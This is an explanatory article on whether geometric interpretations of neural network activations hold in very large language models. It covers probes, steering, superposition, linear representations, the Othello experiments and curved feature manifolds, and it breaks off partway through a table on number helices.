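# Do geometric interpretations of neural networks hold in very large language models?

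## How a network's activations come to have a shape

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training sets the weights. A large language model has billions or trillions of them, and nobody can tell from the weights alone how the model arrives at its answers. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out, and one of its main approaches is geometric. Researchers run text through a model, record the numbers its layers produce (the activations), and treat each list of numbers as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then look for meaning in which points sit close together, which way they shift when a sentence goes from English to French, and whether they trace out a line or a ring.

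Most of what researchers know about these shapes comes from models much smaller than the largest ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the main studies, and the largest open model whose size it lists has 70 billion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion. Discussing whether the same geometry appears in models that large requires some vocabulary.

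### From text to vectors

A transformer, the design behind current language models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a learned vector of hundreds to thousands of numbers, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so "bank" enters the model as the same vector whether the text concerns a river or a deposit. Only the later layers separate the two meanings.

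Each layer works in two steps. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add to the vector they receive instead of replacing it. If $h_\ell$ is one token's vector after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output}_\ell + \text{MLP output}_\ell .$$

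This running vector is the residual stream. Interpretability researchers usually trace this picture to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues apply the equation repeatedly to show that the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. This explains a good part of geometry's appeal here, because if a layer adds an arrow to a point, researchers can hope to find out what the arrow means.

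After the last layer, the model multiplies the rescaled vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives each token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this process.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 61,000 vectors of 7,168 numbers each, counting one per token per layer. The full count is higher because the model carries four residual streams side by side. Each layer takes in a weighted mixture of the four and distributes its result back over them. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another large model with four streams. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. Before measuring anything in a model with several streams,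 an analyst has to choose whether to study one stream, all of them together, or the mixture.

### Length, angle and distance

A representation is the list of activations at one layer for one input. The representational space is the vector space that contains these lists, together with the definitions of length and angle that an analysis assumes. Both definitions come from the inner product, which multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds the results. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by both lengths, and the distance between them is the length of their difference.

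The two-dimensional vectors A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3), C = (6, 8) and D = (−4, 3) are enough to show how these differ.

| Pair | Inner product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 24 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| A and C | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |

C points in exactly the same direction as A but is twice as long, so A's nearest neighbor is C by cosine and B by distance. The inner product of A and D is zero, which means they are perpendicular. The model itself also computes inner products to score each possible next token and to determine how much one position attends to another. This does not establish that the ordinary inner product, which treats all coordinates alike, is the right one for comparing activations, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

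### Reading a vector and changing it

A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, such as a noun being plural or a film review being favourable. (Some authors, including Barez and colleagues, use the word for the direction or curve itself.) Researchers look for features in directions that combine several coordinates. A single coordinate, or neuron, would be the simplest place to look, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates.

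A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a feature from activations. A linear probe learns a direction and takes the inner product of the activations with it. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), point A scores 5, B scores 4.8 and D scores 0, so a threshold of 2 separates A and B from D. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers define the feature. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A researcher who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the activations did not represent the board in any simple form.

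Steering means changing activations during a run, for example by adding a vector, to change what the model does. Adding (3, 4) to D gives (−1, 7) and raises the probe's score from 0 to 5. Whether the output changes to match has to be tested separately. A successful probe shows that information is present in the vector, but Lee and colleagues insist that this is different from showing that later layers use it. Only interventions such as steering provide evidence about whether later layers use the information.

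If each feature needs a direction perpendicular to all the others, a space of 7,168 dimensions can hold at most 7,168 features. Superposition is the idea that networks store more than that by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) describes the toy experiments in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied superposition. They trained tiny networks to compress many artificial features into a few hidden units and then recover them.

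A simple example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, so that the cosine between any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero then recovers the exact strengths, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature is recovered at only half its strength. The average error therefore grows as features coincide more often. Consistent with this, the trained networks in the experiments packed in more features than they had dimensions when features were rare and the nonlinear step was present. Without the nonlinear step, or with features that were active most of the time, they kept the most important features on perpendicular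 directions and dropped the rest.

If large models do something similar, an analyst has to undo the packing. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train for this purpose. It rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary that is several times larger than the number of dimensions. An encoder computes strengths $z$, most of them zero, a decoder $D$ turns them back into a vector, and training minimises

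$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths and penalizes the use of many directions at once, so $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Anthropic researchers used this method to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing its strength made the model write more about the bridge.

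That result is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. Barez and colleagues note that such dictionaries can yield interpretable directions even without superposition, and that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

### Comparing arrangements instead of directions

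Everything so far describes something in one model's space. Researchers can instead record only which inputs lie near each other. For 1,000 sentences, this gives a 1,000 by 1,000 table of similarities, called the representational similarity matrix. The table doesn't show where any concept is, but it provides a common format for comparing models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has vectors of 4,096 numbers and the larger Pro model has vectors of 7,168, so no direction in one is directly a direction in the other, but their tables for the same sentences have the same rows and columns. Rotating the whole space also leaves a table of cosines or distances unchanged.

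The method comes from psychology, where Roger Shepard treated similarity as closeness in a mental space. In the 1960s he developed multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of people's similarity judgments and arranges points so that the distances between them fit the judgments. For colours, the points form a colour wheel. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure with a language model in place of the human participant. Scaling the models' ratings recovered a wheel for colours and a helix for musical tones, with notes an octave apart close together, although the models had learned mostly from text.

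Those experiments used only the models' answers. Neuroscientists build such tables from recorded brain activity, a method called representational similarity analysis. They do this because the neurons in one brain can't be matched one-to-one with those in another, and much the same problem arises when comparing two networks of different widths. The same method can be applied to a network's activations instead of brain recordings.

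The best-known objection to treating similarity as distance also came from psychology. A distance must satisfy three axioms, and Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned all three as descriptions of human judgment. Every object should be at distance zero from itself, yet people do not recognise all pairs of identical stimuli as "same" equally often. Distance should be symmetric, but people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Under the triangle inequality, the distance between two things cannot exceed the distance by way of a third. Tversky's counterexample, adapted from William James, was that Jamaica resembles Cuba (both are in the Caribbean) and Cuba resembles Russia (both were then communist), but Jamaica and Russia are not alike.

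Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, treats objects as sets of features:

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

Here $f$ measures how salient a set of features is. Features that $a$ and $b$ share raise the similarity of $a$ to $b$, and features that only one of them has lower it. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, features unique to $a$, the subject of the comparison, are weighted more heavily than features unique to $b$, and the lesser-known country comes out as more similar to the better-known one than vice versa.

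Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017) turned the Jamaica example into a test in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*. They used Shepard's rule that similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Under that rule, the triangle inequality requires the similarity of A to C to be at least the similarity of A to B times that of B to C. If Jamaica–Cuba scores 0.8 and Cuba–Russia 0.7, Jamaica–Russia must score at least 0.56. They had 431 people rate pairs from triplets such as razor, knife and fork, and found that judgments can break this limit. The test depends on the exponential rule, since a bell-shaped fall-off would set a looser limit.

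Distances between activations satisfy the axioms by construction, so none of this shows that they are faulty. Problems arise when people read them as a measure of what a person, or the model itself, treats as alike. One minus the cosine can break the triangle inequality, as the Caribbean example does. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it is about 0.29 for each neighbouring pair and 1 for the outer pair. But it is symmetric, so it cannot reproduce the judgments about North Korea and China.

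A similarity table also doesn't show how the network uses its vectors. Peng and colleagues trained a 781-million-weight model with four residual streams, set two streams to zero at a time, and then restored one of them. Streams 1 and 3 had relatively similar geometry, but on average restoring stream 3 undid about 82% of the damage to the model's predictions, and restoring stream 1 undid about 67%.

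### Why size could cut either way

A network is overparameterised if it has more units or weights than the function it computes needs. The definition of "needs" varies between theorems, and a very large network does not automatically qualify. One common criterion is having more weights than training examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about twenty for every weight, so it does not meet this criterion if each token counts as an example. It could still have far more units or weights than a particular task requires.

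A larger model has more dimensions, which might make its geometry cleaner. With a third dimension, the three crowded features above can be perpendicular, which removes the error when two of them occur together. This assumes that the number of features stays the same, but a larger model may learn more of them and be as crowded as before.

A network with spare room can also compute the same thing in more ways. Suppose a network has to output its input $x$, and its output depends only on the first of its two hidden units. It could store $(x, 0)$, so that the activations lie on a straight line, or $(x, x^2)$, so that they lie on a parabola. The outputs are identical, but the activations for the inputs 0 and 3 are 3 apart in the first version and about 9.5 apart in the second. The task doesn't favour either version, although training might.

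Researchers have reached four conclusions about what they can learn from such shapes. Some hold the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a network represents all concepts (in the strong form) or some concepts (in the weak form) as straight directions. Others argue that many features vary along curves and surfaces, such as a circle for the days of the week, and that a single direction misses their structure. A more cautious group does not try to label anything inside a single model and compares only how different systems arrange the same inputs. A fourth group argues that what a network computes does little to determine its internal geometry, so a shape may result from how training happened to go rather than from what the task requires.

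## The view that concepts are straight directions

Elhage and colleagues argue in their work on superposition that features stored as straight directions are easy for later layers to use. Attention modules and MLPs multiply the residual stream by a matrix, which amounts to computing many inner products at once. A neuron in the next layer can therefore pick out a feature that lies along one direction with a single inner product, while a feature that lies along a curve may need a further nonlinear step first. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) adds that straight directions also help researchers. Because the residual stream is a sum, any linear readout of it splits exactly into one contribution per component, so an analyst can trace where a piece of information came from.

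*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact formal version. Each concept $C_i$ has a vector $c_i$, and the activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n .$$

If this view is right, researchers can read a concept with a linear probe and change it by adding a vector. One or both of these methods have worked in many cases. Lee and colleagues tabulate studies that report directions for film-review sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning, refusal and truthfulness, in models from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-2 70B.

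### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a small language model, "king" minus "queen" was roughly equal to "man" minus "woman". This suggested a test using questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", where the predicted answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to b minus a plus c. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on such questions. In 2016 Anna Gladkova and colleagues published a larger collection, the Big Analogy Test Set (BATS), on which GloVe scored below 30%. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether researchers see linear structure depends on the model, the test set and the linguistic feature.

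The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" was rare until Elhage and colleagues stated the idea for neural networks in general in 2022. Lee and colleagues found five papers that had used the phrase by the end of that year and 612 by December 2025, though its meaning varies among them. The strong form covers all features, so one solid counterexample would refute it. Researchers have proposed several, including circles for the days of the week. The weak form is much harder to refute because it covers only some features, and a defender can always reply that a feature that failed the test was not one of them.

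*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a causal form of this view. This form concerns pairs of outputs that differ in only one concept, and is precise enough to prove theorems about.

### What a direction has to do

Park and colleagues start from the model's last step. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the final activation vector for a text $x$, and let $\gamma(y)$ be the vector that the output matrix holds for token $y$. The probability of the next token is a softmax of their inner products:

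$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))} .$$

A concept here is anything that can change while everything else stays the same. The pairs king/queen and man/woman illustrate the concept male→female. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Male→female and English→French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English→French and English→Russian are not.

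Saying that such a concept has a direction commonly means one of three things. In the subspace sense, the differences $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman})-\gamma(\text{man})$ are parallel. In the measurement sense, a linear probe on $\lambda(x)$ gives the probability of the concept. In the intervention sense, adding some vector to $\lambda(x)$ changes the concept without changing other concepts.

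The softmax ties the subspace idea to measurement. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the sum in the denominator, which leaves

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

If all the male→female differences point along one direction $\bar\gamma$, the right-hand side is a positive number times $\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma$, which is a linear probe that needs no training. It may mix in fewer unrelated concepts than a trained probe. For example, if French texts happened to be mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French could also pick up gender, while a direction computed from word pairs would not.

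By the same equation, adding $v$ to $\lambda(x)$ changes the log ratio by $v\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$. A steering vector for gender therefore needs a positive inner product with the gender direction and a zero inner product with the direction of every separable concept. These conditions don't require it to be the gender direction itself.

### Why the softmax leaves angles open

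Training affects these vectors only through the inner products $\lambda\cdot\gamma$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves these products unchanged. Adding the same vector to every $\gamma$ also makes no difference, because it shifts all the scores for a text by the same amount. But $A$ can change the angles between vectors. In two dimensions, for example, if $A$ sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), two perpendicular vectors end up 45 degrees apart.

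| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| French direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Angle between them | 90° | 45° |
| Text vector | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Inner products with gender and French | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |

Both versions make identical predictions, so the training objective does not favor a right angle between two concept directions over a 45-degree angle. The cosine between them could have almost any value.

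Park and colleagues' remedy is to choose an inner product on purpose. A causal inner product has the form $\langle u,v\rangle_C = u^\top M v$, with $M$ chosen so that separable concepts come out perpendicular. In the right-hand column of the table,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

does this. Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by $M$ gives (1, −1), whose ordinary inner product is 1 with the gender direction and 0 with the French direction. So (1, −1) is exactly the steering vector for gender. Park and colleagues prove that this holds in general, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space. A causal inner product turns the direction that measures a concept into the direction that changes it, and this is how it unifies the three ideas.

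*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) builds on the difference between the two kinds of direction. A probe and a steering vector are lists of the same length, but they respond in opposite ways to a change of coordinates, and identifying one with the other requires adding an inner product. The paper treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims about different objects.

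To find $M$ in a real model, Park and colleagues assume that knowing whether a random word from the vocabulary is French hardly helps you predict whether it is male or female. This assumption narrows the choice of $M$ but leaves one free number per dimension. They take the simplest option, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token vectors, and say they have no principle for preferring it. Using it amounts to whitening the space, which means rescaling it so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction.

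They tested this on the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each concept they averaged the differences over all word pairs but one, then checked whether the remaining pair pointed the same way. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the pairs lined up much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. This is an easier test than the one GloVe failed, since a pair only has to point roughly the right way and no particular word has to rank first. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from single words, also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia. For the text "Long live the", adding a little of the gender steering vector moved "Queen" to the top of the list of next words, and adding more pushed "king" out of the top five.

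The theorems cover only the last layer, because the softmax formula applies only there. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and leave intermediate layers to later work. Lee and colleagues point out that probing and steering, which supply the evidence, often work best in the middle of a model, where the theorems don't apply. In one study of a 28-layer model, performance peaked at layer 15. The theory also requires concepts that single tokens can express. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives truthfulness and sycophancy as examples of concepts that are hard to fit into the theory. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) covers intermediate layers and names such as Babe Ruth, which take more than one token.

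### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that next-token training, rather than chance, pushes models towards parallel word pairs. In their simplified picture of language, a text settles some yes-or-no concepts and the next token settles the rest. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen".

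Jiang and colleagues' first result concerns texts that don't settle a concept, such as whether the next word is male or female. Suppose the model gives the same log odds for male against female in all such texts, whatever the other concepts are. Then $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman})-\gamma(\text{man})$ have the same inner product with each of those text vectors, so the two differences have the same projection onto the space those vectors span. Jiang and colleagues admit that constant log odds is a strong assumption for real language.

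Their main result concerns texts that do settle the concept. In these texts the wrong word should have probability zero, which a softmax approaches only as the inner products grow without limit, so training keeps increasing them. If the text vectors stay fixed, this becomes a standard classification problem, in which gradient descent is known to converge to the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The problem is the same for every word pair for that concept, so all the pairs end up parallel. The proof treats one concept at a time with a simplified loss and does not describe all of training.

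In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1. In LLaMA-2, the differences between vectors for French and Spanish texts aligned better with the corresponding word directions than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. The theory seems to predict the alignment correctly, but not how strong it is.

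The linear encoding of truth needs another explanation, because truth isn't a property of the next token. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that false statements tend to appear together. In a corpus of news articles, about 2.1% of the event mentions with a definite label were false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. A model can therefore predict the rest of a text slightly better if it tracks whether the text has been true so far.

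Researchers tested the idea by training a one-layer transformer on short sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. In 99% of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. The model memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe started to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500.

Their analysis of an even simpler version explains how a direction for truth can arise. Attention adds a vector for the attribute the model has memorised and subtracts one for the attribute in the text, with a similar pair of terms for the subject. These terms largely cancel when the statement is true, leaving a shorter vector than when it is false. A linear probe can't detect this difference in length directly, but the model then divides each vector by its length. This enlarges the other components more for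 true statements than for false ones, which a linear probe can detect. The enlarged components also make the model more confident about the next attribute.

Llama-3-8B behaved in line with this account. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in its middle and late layers. False sentences earlier in the text made the correct answer less likely, and adding the difference between the average "true" and average "false" activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again. Ravfogel and colleagues call this one possible mechanism among others. When every training sequence was true, the fully trained small models did not develop the direction, so the direction depends on the data as well as the architecture.

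Training data seems to matter for other relations too. Lee and colleagues describe work by Jack Merullo and others in which a linear map took countries to their capitals but failed for companies and their CEOs, a relation whose pairs appear together less often in the training text. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a theorem in *All or None* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. This fits the example in the table, where the change of coordinates altered the angle between two directions but would have kept parallel word pairs parallel.

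### How many directions fit

A large model would need room for a great many directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how many dimensions $d$ it takes to hold $m$ features when at most $k$ of them are active at once. They separate two claims that researchers often run together. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature vectors $a_j$ times their strengths $z_j$. Linear accessibility means that a probe vector $b_i$ recovers each strength $z_i$, up to an error $\varepsilon$, with one inner product:

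$$b_i\cdot h = \sum_j z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)\approx z_i .$$

For this to work, $b_i\cdot a_i$ should be close to 1 and $b_i\cdot a_j$ close to 0 for every other feature $j$. The feature vectors do not have to be perpendicular. If "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), the vectors are 45 degrees apart, but the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) still recover both strengths exactly. Cosines between feature vectors are therefore a poor guide to whether a model can distinguish the features.

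With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. We can get an upper bound on the dimensions needed by using each feature's unit vector as its probe and keeping every inner product between different features below $\varepsilon/k$. At most $k$ features are active, so the total interference stays below $\varepsilon$. Random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have inner products of about $1/\sqrt d$, and the largest inner product among $m$ of them is about $\sqrt{\log m/d}$. Keeping the largest below $\varepsilon/k$ requires a number of dimensions that grows like $k^2\log m$.

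The lower bound shows that no other arrangement of features can use far fewer dimensions. When $d$ is too small, every large group of features must contain a pair that interferes noticeably. A result from graph theory then implies that many features interfere with the same probe, and that at least $k$ of them shift its output in the same direction. An input that activates those features makes the probe fail. The dimension must therefore grow at least like $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. If arbitrary nonlinear decoding is allowed, classical results show that a dimension of order $k\log(m/k)$ is enough.

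For a billion features, leaving out the constant factors, the formulas give these values.

| Features active at once | Nonlinear decoding | Linear probes, lower bound | Linear probes, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 800 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 35,000 | 210,000 |

These values show how the required width grows, but they don't estimate the width itself because the missing constants depend on the error allowed. The possible number of features grows exponentially with width, which supports the idea of superposition. But the number that can be active together and still be read linearly grows only with about the square root of the width. A model four times as wide has room for vastly more features, but linear probes can read only about twice as many at once. The bounds require every combination of $k$ features to work, so a real model may need fewer dimensions if the worst combinations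 never occur in text.

### The Othello board

The best-known test of the hypothesis inside a model's middle layers at first produced evidence against it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in Othello, a game in which players capture each other's discs by flipping them to their own colour. Nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the transformer's activations, but linear probes did poorly, so the model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

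Nanda and colleagues used the same eight-layer model in the experiment described earlier, in which linear probes did poorly on "black" and "white" but almost perfectly on "mine" and "yours". At their weakest, the colour probes scored barely more than the 61.8% from guessing each square's most common state. The "mine" and "yours" probes scored 91% at the earliest point tested. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical figures.

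Simple arithmetic explains the gap. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a disc is black when the two numbers are equal and white when they differ. Its colour therefore depends on their product, which no weighted sum of the two numbers with a threshold can compute. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which would explain why the original study succeeded with one.

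There is a good argument that the new labels rescue the hypothesis rather than make it unfalsifiable, because they led to a further test that could have failed. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.7 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method, which edited activations through a nonlinear probe. The result would be hard to explain if the direction were just a by-product of convenient labels.

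The worry is that if "mine" and "yours" had also failed, researchers could have kept trying other labels, with no rule for when to give up on linearity. Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear representation should name the model, the layer, the feature, the distribution of inputs and the error it allows. It should also state whether it means only that the information is present or also that the model uses it. Stated that way, the claim is false for black and white but true for "mine" and "yours" in this model.

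In that form the hypothesis is testable, but it no longer covers models in general. A result for an eight-layer Othello model is no evidence about a language model with 1.6 trillion weights, and Lee and colleagues note that the tests have to be repeated for each new model because each has its own space.

### Perpendicular by default

Supporters have also relied on right angles between concept directions. In the LLaMA-2 experiments, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to hierarchies such as mammals within animals. The extended theory predicts that the direction distinguishing mammals from other animals is perpendicular to the direction for animals, and that sibling categories form the corners of a simplex (a triangle,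 a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent).

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (Golechha and Nandi, 2024) ran that paper's code on categories where the pattern should not appear. Words for joy were roughly perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories made up of random words, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", were also perpendicular and formed simplices.

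Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Their cosines average zero and have a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. That is 0.022 for Gemma 2B, the model in these experiments, which has 2,048 dimensions, and 0.012 for a model with 7,168. A right angle is therefore weaker evidence in a larger model. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a fuller version of the objection, adds that whitening pushes token vectors towards right angles by design, and that an untrained output matrix gives the same result.

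Lee and colleagues describe a reply from Park's group that relies on a more specific prediction. If "mammal" is "animal" plus something perpendicular, then the mammal vector minus the animal vector should be perpendicular to the animal vector. Two unrelated random vectors would fail this test, because their difference would point partly away from the vector that was subtracted. In Gemma 2B, the cosines were near zero for true pairs but not for pairs with a shuffled parent.

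This reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose six token vectors, a to f, are perpendicular and have length 1, and an invented category contains a, b and c. The category's average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting it from a gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), whose inner product with the average is exactly zero. With the average of d, e and f as a shuffled parent, the cosine is −0.5. The meaningless category passes the test and its shuffled version fails because the true parent's average includes the child. Park's group also estimates each concept from the words that belong to it, so words for mammals help to determine the animal vector. A more convincing control would use made-up hierarchies with the same nesting.

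The objection is weaker against the claim about parallel word pairs. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated differences are unlikely to line up by chance, so agreement across 26 concepts still needs an explanation.

There is also better evidence that hierarchies shape the geometry. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) started from the observation that words close together in WordNet, a database of word meanings, tend to appear near each other in text. They predicted that the directions along which word vectors vary most would therefore separate broad groups first, such as plants from animals, and finer ones later, such as birds from fish. Gemma's output vectors matched this prediction much better than the same vectors shuffled among the words, so high dimensionality alone can't explain the match. *Displacement Geometry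 Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) also reports the parent–child right angle at every layer, although the theory covers only the last one.

But Nava and Wyart reproduced the right-angle pattern from their co-occurrence formula without using a language model. They conclude that the geometry is real and may well be useful to a model, but that word statistics are enough to produce it.

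## The view that concepts are curves and surfaces

The days of the week form a loop, so placing them along a straight line would put two neighbouring days at opposite ends. Some researchers argue that models place such concepts along curves instead, and that straight directions are only the simplest shapes inside a network. They call these shapes feature manifolds, which are curves or surfaces in activation space along which the value of one feature varies, such as the day, the year or the colour. Mathematicians use "manifold" more strictly, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) concede in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the word is partly convention and "partly hope".

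### Circles for days, helices for numbers

The weekday circle comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). The paper counts a feature as multidimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. Without this restriction, any two unrelated directions could be combined and called a two-dimensional feature. A circle qualifies because its coordinates depend on each other however it is rotated. When one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

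To search for such features, they grouped sparse autoencoder directions that had high cosine similarity to one another and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In some of the groups from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months lay around circles in calendar order.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the circle affected the answers. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. For each question, the researchers took the vector at the starting day, moved its position on the circle to another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole vector from a question about the other day, so two dimensions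 were enough to set the starting day for the later layers.

This doesn't show that the models add days by moving around the circle. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about what guessing would give. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, whose months also form a circle, works out what month is six months after August by ordinary addition. It computes 14 and then converts that to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12, as they would for a circle of months.

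The same periods had already turned up in Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They modelled the vector for a number $a$ as

$$h_a \approx C\,\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big)^{\!\top},$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period this would be an ordinary helix, because the cosine and sine trace a circle and the term $a$ stretches it out into a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add numbers by adding angles. With period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 lies at 252 degrees and 5 at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

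To test this, they gave the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J a prompt with the wrong first number. They then replaced that number's vector with the helix point for the right number and measured how much the right answer's score rose. They compared the helix with the whole original vector, with its first nine principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), and with a polynomial curve, also with nine terms.

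| Task | Whole vector | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
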